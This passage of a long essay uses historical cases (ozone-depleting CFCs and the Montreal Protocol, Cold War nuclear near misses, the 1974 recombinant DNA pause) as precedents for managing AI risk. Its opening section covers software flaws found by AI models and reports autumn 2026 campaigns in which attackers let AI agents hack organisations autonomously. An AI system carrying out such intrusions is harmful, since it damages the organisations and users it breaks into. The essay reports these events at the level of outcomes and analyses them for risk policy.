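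That evidence covers only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed, so it could miss a growing backlog. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the Glasswing firms. At that rate they would have disclosed fewer than 3,000 extra flaws in six months, although Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. Companies may since have quietly repaired many of the others, but outsiders can't tell how many.

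A published patch also protects only those who install it, and many users are still as slow to install patches as they were with Code Red. The credit rating agency Moody's put the median time to patch exploited flaws at 87 days.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers were using AI well before open-weight models caught up with Mythos 5. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, found that AI was measurably changing how fast people found and exploited flaws, and what kinds of flaws they found. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three campaigns in which attackers used AI as an assistant or let it operate on its own. The security company GreyNoise reported a campaign run by AI that compromised 395 organisations in 48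 countries.

So many critical flaws became public in October that security workers began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. Lambert took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, linked nine October incidents at platforms for AI developers to a trend of attacks by AI agents, and reported explosive growth in successful attacks of this kind during November. They work for Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks and so benefits from alarm, but several other firms have reported similar findings.

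Mosk's results do not conflict with these reports, because the results mostly cover an earlier period. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms uses flaws published by the end of May, and the one-month comparison with Chinese firms uses flaws published by the end of August. The study therefore measured what happened while defenders had the better tools. It cannot show how well their repairs will work now that anyone can download a model comparable to Mythos 5. AI would also help criminals who break into networks through stolen passwords or old, unpatched flaws, and they would not need any of the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

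The head start probably did some good. Some of the world's most widely used software now has fewer serious flaws than it would otherwise have had, and publishing the flaws caused no visible surge in attacks. But the benefit went mainly to large, mostly American firms, and people who rely on Chinese products or on small open-source projects got less of it.

More time alone would have done little for the open-source projects. At the pace of September and October, another six months would have produced about 700 more patches, while Anthropic's models kept finding flaws much faster than that. More maintainers and reviewers, or AI tools that write fixes maintainers can trust, would have made the same seven months more useful. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, which some partners now use to both find flaws and write patches. It gave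 $4 million to open-source organisations.

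## The ozone layer: acting on a hazard whose damage outlasts its cause

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) go on destroying ozone for decades after factories stop making them. This makes them harder to deal with than a software flaw, which can do no more harm to a computer once its owner installs a patch. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

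Chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and by the early 1970s companies also used them in spray cans, foams and solvents. Their chemical stability made kitchens safer, but it also allowed them to reach the ozone layer.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and do not wash out in rain. Winds mix them around the world and, over several years, carry them into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks the molecules apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

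Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen. In the second, a loose oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, removes that atom from the chlorine. The chlorine can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

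The damage lasts because it depends on how much CFC has accumulated, and the atmosphere removes CFCs very slowly. If *C* is the amount in the atmosphere, *E* is yearly emissions and *τ* (tau) is the average time a molecule survives, then roughly:

yearly change in *C* = *E* − *C*/*τ*

The atmospheric lifetime *τ* is about 52 years for CFC-11, once common in foams, and about 102 years for CFC-12, once the main refrigerant. If all emissions stopped today, half the CFC-11 would still be in the air after 36 years and half the CFC-12 after 71. In practice, emissions continue after production ends because old refrigerators and insulation keep leaking.

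Even a large cut in emissions can leave the stock growing. Suppose emissions of a gas with a *τ* of 100 years have long grown by 5% a year. The stock then also grows by 5% a year while 1% of it breaks down, so each year's emissions equal 6% of the stock. To stop the growth, emissions have to fall to 1% of the stock, a cut of five-sixths. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that CFC emissions had to be cut by about 85% to stop the growth.

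### A correct theory and a shrinking forecast

The British scientist James Lovelock detected CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would go. In June 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, they published the theory that CFCs break up in the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

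Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. Most other countries did much less. The bans were cheap because a pump or another gas could do the same job. They did not cover CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents, and by the mid-1980s growth in those uses had largely offset the decline in sprays.

The chemical industry resisted going further. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it argued against acting on an unproven theory. When the EPA proposed limits on the remaining uses in 1980, producers and users formed a lobby group to oppose them. DuPont then largely stopped researching substitutes, which would have cost customers more and which no law required.

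Scientific forecasts gave the industry some support. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the world would eventually lose about 7% of its ozone, and in 1979 it raised the estimate to more than 16%. As chemists measured the reactions better, the estimate fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982, and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. An official reading the 1984 report could reasonably have concluded that the problem was going away.

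### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a fall in ozone above Halley, a research station on the Antarctic coast. In the 1960s, all the ozone above Halley in October, compressed to the pressure at ground level, would have made a layer about 3 millimetres thick. By 1984 the layer would have been less than 2 millimetres thick. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software marked them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

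| | Forecast in 1984 | Observed over Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 2% to 4% of the global total | More than a third of the October total |
| Time taken | Many decades | About ten years |
| Main altitude | Around 40 km | Around 12 to 20 km |
| Main chemistry | Reactions between gases | Reactions on cloud particles |

The theory was right about the cause but badly wrong about where, when and how fast the damage would come, because the models had left out clouds. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in two compounds that do not attack ozone. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form. The two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms. The two-step cycle is slow at this height because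 loose oxygen atoms are scarce. Instead, pairs of ClO molecules join, and sunlight then frees their chlorine to attack ozone again.

Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and in September 1987 measurements from a research aircraft flying into the hole showed that ozone dropped sharply wherever ClO rose. Explaining the hole therefore took scientists a little over two years, and it would probably have taken much longer if Molina and Rowland had not already identified a likely cause.

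### A treaty designed to be revised

Governments had begun negotiating before anyone outside a few research groups knew about the ozone hole. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits. On 16 September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates had deliberately left the hole out of the talks because its cause was still unproven. The hole must still have made ministers at home more willing to sign, though historians disagree about how much.

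By the calculation above, halving CFCs would not have stopped chlorine from rising. But the negotiators had made the treaty easy to tighten. Expert panels review the science, technology and costs at least every four years. If governments cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both rich and developing members can bring forward the deadlines for chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment.

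| Meeting | Limit on CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None by 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and a fund paid their extra costs. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country could not profit by refusing to join. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far, and in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029.

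This worked partly because few companies made CFCs. Five firms made all the CFCs produced in the United States, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The large producers also expected to sell the replacements. By the US government's estimates, the benefits were large enough to justify the cuts even if no other country joined.

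Several important substitutes were not on the market in 1987, although their availability is often given as another reason for the treaty. DuPont resumed its research on them only in 1986, when regulation again looked likely. The prospect of a treaty did much to bring about these substitutes, which then made the treaty affordable.

Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone in the way CFCs do, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10% to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That year governments extended the protocol to cover HFCs, and 175 of its 198 members have since ratified the change. Worldwide production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023. The secretariat argues that controlling production suited HFCs better than the emissions targets of the climate treaties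 did, because substitutes existed for many of their uses. This is also a reason to be cautious about copying the protocol for dangers that have no ready substitute.

Richard Stolarski, who had studied chlorine and ozone since the early 1970s, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the protocol to work as well as it did.

### A simulated world without the protocol

Stolarski also helped to estimate what the treaty prevented. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, ran a model of the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds in which unregulated production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, when summer sunlight in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes.

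In the tropics, according to Newman and colleagues, ozone in the lower stratosphere would have stayed constant until about 2053 and then collapsed to nearly zero by 2058, because the air there would have cooled enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Someone watching only tropical measurements would have seen about fifty years of reassuring data before the collapse. By then, so much chlorine would have accumulated that even a complete ban could not have restored the ozone for many decades.

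The simulation probably overestimates the treaty's benefit, because it assumes that nobody would have reacted to eighty years of worsening sunburn and skin cancer. Some countries had restricted CFCs before the treaty, and more would have followed. The simulation is better evidence of how dangerous it would have been to delay action until people could feel the harm.

### Slow recovery and gaps in monitoring

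Every four years the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies stay in place. The Antarctic recovery would come 79 years after the protocol. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency.

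One year's ozone hole is weak evidence about whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects the layer to recover later this century. The hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the atmosphere had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

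The most serious known violation of the protocol came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues found that since 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. Emissions had apparently risen by about 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 other scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China, where investigators had found foam manufacturers using the banned gas. After China enforced the ban more strictly, global emissions fell back within about a year.

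Monitoring detected the cheating only after about six years, and it located much of the source because two stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world have no such stations. At their November 2026 meeting, members of the protocol discussed building more stations and acting against illegal trade but could not agree on either, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Two months earlier, WMO had warned that the ability to track the layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

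A legal exemption may now matter more than cheating. The protocol allows companies to use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that governments allowed this because they assumed only 0.5% would escape. The true figure is about 3.6%, and feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together, these figures imply that feedstock emissions in 2024 were about nineteen times what a regulator would have estimated for 2000. At current rates, these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. The 2022 assessment gave a much earlier date, 2040. The dates probably differ because the new estimate tracks the chemicals, while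 ozone itself can recover sooner as greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere. Governments have tightened other rules and can still close this exemption.

### Adaptation, anticipation or luck

People have cited CFCs as a precedent for AI, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, in a 2013 study. It therefore matters what kind of success this was. The spray can bans of the 1970s were anticipation in the strict sense, because governments acted on a specific prediction before anyone had observed harm. The prediction is a good counterexample to Wildavsky's claim that he could find no important forecast made in his lifetime. But it persuaded only a few countries to give up the uses that were easiest to replace.

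The protocol is harder to classify. Ozone loss had begun by 1987, but few if any people had identifiably fallen ill from it, and the delegates were mainly trying to prevent losses that models projected for the next century. The stricter deadlines of 1990 and 1992 were closer to reactive adaptation, since they followed proof of what caused the hole and measurements of ozone loss elsewhere. Preparedness helped throughout. Halley's ozone record dated from the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme unrelated to CFCs.

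The ozone hole was also an unusually harmless warning. The worst ozone loss came early and over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives, and scientists could show the public a satellite picture of it.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought the world had been luckier still, because industry could have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. An atom of bromine destroys roughly sixty times as much ozone as an atom of chlorine, largely because bromine does not stay bound in harmless compounds and so needs no polar clouds to release it. In his Nobel lecture, Crutzen said that bromine compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky", since nobody had considered before 1974 what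 chlorine or bromine from industry might do to the atmosphere.

Bromine costs more than chlorine, so manufacturers had a reason to prefer CFCs, which made Crutzen's scenario less likely than what happened. But they chose CFCs without knowing how they would affect ozone. Manufacturers did use bromine compounds called halons in fire extinguishers, in much smaller quantities, and the protocol later banned halon production too. In Crutzen's scenario, stations such as Halley would have recorded the ozone loss, but chemists would have had to work out its cause from the beginning while bromine kept accumulating.

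## Nuclear weapons: learning from near misses when the full disaster allows no second try

The first limits on CFCs were too weak, and governments tightened them in 1990 and 1992. A full nuclear war would probably leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine as smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. The estimate depends heavily on how much smoke would reach the stratosphere, but a far smaller toll would still irreversibly harm the countries involved. Anyone trying to prevent such a war has therefore had to learn from near misses, which is why people who fear irreversible harm from AI often cite this case.

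### Cuba and the submarine B-59

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. According to the US State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, all the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for an air strike followed by an invasion. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded that American missiles leave Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer, while his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would soon go anyway. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

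An invasion would have been more dangerous than the Joint Chiefs knew. Soviet nuclear warheads had been in Cuba since 4 October, and US intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have fired at a landing force.

The closest call may have happened at sea, without either leader knowing. The Soviet navy had sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. US Navy ships hunted one of them, B-59, and dropped practice charges to signal that it should surface. B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October to recharge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, has reconstructed what happened next from Soviet officers' recollections. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine with searchlights on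 and fired their guns past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below at once. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

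In 2002 the archive's director told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. The evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. The officers who described the order had not witnessed the exchange on the tower, and they gave their accounts more than thirty years later. Arkhipov had witnessed it, but in his only known public talk about that night, in 1997, he mentioned neither the nuclear order nor his own part in stopping it. No one can know how Kennedy would have responded to losing a few ships. Still, a blocked stairway and one calm officer probably helped prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon.

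The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted that December, and the public first heard of it in 1995. Officials in Washington, and perhaps in Moscow, spent 1963 drawing lessons from the crisis without knowing about one of its most dangerous moments.

### False alarms in Colorado

By the late 1970s the United States had satellites that could detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that could track the missile in flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) combined their data at its headquarters in Colorado and sent the results to other command posts. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about thirty minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

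On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoir of Robert Gates, who heard the story from President Carter's security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brzezinski got a call saying that 250 missiles were on their way, then another saying there were 2,200. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. Software that simulated a Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, had somehow reached the live displays. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, though he was not on board.

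A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and bomber crews started their engines. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that every command post recognised the error within minutes. The satellites and radars showed no launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The fault recurred, and the crews started their engines a second time.

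Hart and Goldwater also counted how often staff had to evaluate a signal between January 1979 and June 1980.

| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine, for events that posed no threat | 3,703 |
| To evaluate a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, which brings in senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack, which brings in the president | 0 |

The four threat assessments concerned the alarms of 9 November and 3 June, a real launch of four Soviet missiles in a training exercise, and part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The falling rocket led to a 4 a.m. phone call to Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, that made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

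Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machines' mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, arguing that if the same alarms had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, nervous officers might have launched bombers or done something worse. People had also dealt with false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, but that is only one crisis, and few people outside the military knew of those warnings until many years later.

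### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite centre near Moscow, told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Radar operators had seen no missiles, and he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50.

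*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight caused the alarm. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana had lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

Petrov made a brave and correct decision, but he was probably one safeguard among several. Many accounts credit him with saving the world. They assume that the Soviet Union would have fired its missiles as soon as its computers reported an attack, which is probably wrong. Soviet commanders planned to retaliate only after warheads had exploded on Soviet territory, and several levels of command above Petrov would have checked the alarm. The broadcaster RFE/RL quotes a statement from Russia's UN mission that nobody would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of data from a single system. The mission had an obvious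 interest in saying so, and frightened leaders do not always follow procedure.

### What governments changed

During the Cuban crisis, Washington needed more than twelve hours to receive and translate one of Khrushchev's messages. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, recounts that people had proposed a direct link between Washington and Moscow as early as 1958, without success. The United States proposed it again six weeks after the crisis, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963. The hotline was a pair of teletype machines, not the red telephone shown in films. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to reassure Moscow, and the Soviet premier used it to warn of a clash. Miller points out that leaders can also use a hotline to deceive each other and that it might not survive the first nuclear explosions. A hotline could not have helped with B-59, because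 neither leader knew what was happening there.

Kennedy ordered coded locks for warheads four months before the Cuban crisis, in anticipation of misuse that had not yet happened. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records his decision to buy them for all the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. His science adviser expected the locks to stop a mentally ill individual, or a military unit acting without orders in a tense moment, from setting off a weapon. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had recommended such devices after inspecting NATO bases.

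The false alarms led to quick and specific repairs. Within eleven months of the November 1979 alarm, NORAD had a separate building for testing software away from the live system. After June 1980, it changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added a display that showed its staff what they were sending to the other command posts. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's figures with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently added a backup satellite the year after Petrov's alarm. It watched the missile fields from a different angle, so that reflected sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

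None of this gave leaders more time. Brzezinski thought Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Defense secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect another false alarm someday and to rely on people to catch it. In the late 1970s, American planners had also made launching missiles while under attack a standard option. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought this weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was real. The United States and Russia still keep hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes.

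Near misses do less to explain the arms treaties. The State Department counts the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests as a result of the Cuban missile crisis, though public alarm about radioactive fallout also contributed. The ban did not limit the number of weapons, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended.

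### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases, although inspections stopped in 2020. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. No talks were under way when the six months ended, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations would take a long time and should already have started, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

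The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and agreed no limits (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the statement as a repetition of one that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985. A treaty abolished a whole class of missiles two years after that earlier statement, but Reagan and Gorbachev's governments were already negotiating in 1985.

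A country can maintain its own warning procedures without another country's agreement, so those lessons are easier to keep than a treaty, which lasts only while both sides want it.

### What eighty-one years without nuclear war prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Some people take this as proof that the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a clean record can prove. If the probability of nuclear war is *p* in every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that fits the record at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

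(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 81 years without a war, the yearly probability could still be as high as 3/81, or 3.7%.

| Yearly probability of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
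| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The record is therefore compatible with nuclear war in the next century being either almost certain or very unlikely. It does count against the highest risks, since 81 years without nuclear war are about twenty times as likely at a risk of 0.1% a year as at 3.7%. But they are only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, and over a century those two rates imply about a 10% and a 63% chance of war.

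The rule also treats every year as equally dangerous, but 1962 was plainly more dangerous than most. If nearly all the risk comes from a few crises, the estimate should be based on the number of crises the world has survived, which is much smaller than 81. Surviving five crises would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 45% in each.

Near misses provide more evidence than nuclear wars because they are more common. But using them to estimate the probability of nuclear war requires judging how likely each one was to end in war. Two reasonable people's estimates for B-59 or Petrov's alarm could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

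### Whether survival hides the risk

The historical record can also understate the risk of catastrophes that could kill everyone, as Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), because people can study the past only where people have survived. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 100 planets suffer the catastrophe, and 90 of those have no survivors. Of the 910 planets with survivors, only 10 have the catastrophe in their records. Historians using those records would put the risk of the catastrophe at about 1.1%, when it was really 10%.

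If *P* is the probability of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that it kills everyone, the true risk is larger than the recorded one by this factor:

(1 − *PQ*) / (1 − *Q*)

The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches 1. A catastrophe that always killed everyone would never appear in anybody's records, however common it was.

The distortion is probably small for nuclear war, because even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive. If *Q* was 10%, the historians in the example would estimate the risk at 9.1% instead of 10%.

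Philosophers have also disputed the reasoning itself. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record does not mislead survivors in this way. One reason to agree is that survival is itself evidence of lower risk. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of human extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Humanity's chance of surviving 81 years would be 44% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower, so its survival should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to about 68%. On the strongest version of the anthropic shadow argument, the probability stays at 50%, because anyone considering the question was bound to find that humanity had survived.

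The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story, from a debate about the origin of the universe, shows why that is odd. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

The story fits people who were already alive in 1945. It is harder to apply to someone born in 1990, who would never have existed if everyone had died in 1983. Some philosophers reply that we should treat our own existence as evidence for theories on which more people exist, which removes the anthropic shadow. Philosophers have not settled whether this reply is right. Bostrom has objected that the same rule would make us almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains enormous numbers of people.

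Near misses largely avoid this dispute because they leave witnesses. If nuclear war had been very likely since 1945, a world that survived by luck should have records of many narrow escapes. This assumes that the people involved reported them, and B-59's commanders did not report theirs.

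## Recombinant DNA, the year 2000 bug and mirror life: acting before any harm

Nuclear planners had false alarms to learn from, but in three other cases people tried to prevent a harm before it had caused serious damage or a near miss. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, and companies and governments repaired their software before 1 January 2000. Since 2024, scientists have been trying to stop anyone from creating mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist.

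### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher who heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg could not rule out that they would spread cancer, so he put off the experiment.

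A year later Mertz helped to discover a much easier way of joining DNA. Until then, technical difficulty had made the hazards seem distant, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*. With the new method, many laboratories could soon do such work. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

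The pause was meant to last until an international meeting could decide what to do. About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg noticed that they saw the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. One scientist warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and perhaps legislation. On the last day, the attendees agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions based on each experiment's estimated risk.

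The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, issued detailed rules in June 1976. The rules banned a few experiments and required physical and biological containment for the rest. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. Some of the riskier experiments required a strain in which no more than one bacterium in 100 million would survive in natural conditions. Breeding such a strain took more than a year, much longer than people at Asilomar had expected.

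NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists in gut bacteria concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was so poorly suited to living in people that adding foreign DNA would not make it cause epidemics. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then tested a risk close to the one that had first worried Pollack. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected with the virus. NIH relaxed the rules in 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

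This was trial and error that kept the errors small, the same approach Morone and Woodhouse found regulators taking with chemicals. The delay was modest. Scientists had bacteria making human insulin by 1978, and the drug reached the market in 1982. James Watson still came to regret signing the 1974 letter, because he thought the danger had been imaginary.

### What Asilomar left out

Katja Grace studied Asilomar to check the common story that scientists had spotted a danger in advance and reduced it, and to see what it might teach people about AI. MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) announced the study and its interviews, including one with Berg. The scientists acted before any known harm but not far ahead of the technology, since laboratories could already do the experiments when the letter appeared. It is harder to say whether they reduced a danger, because later research suggested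 that there had been little danger.

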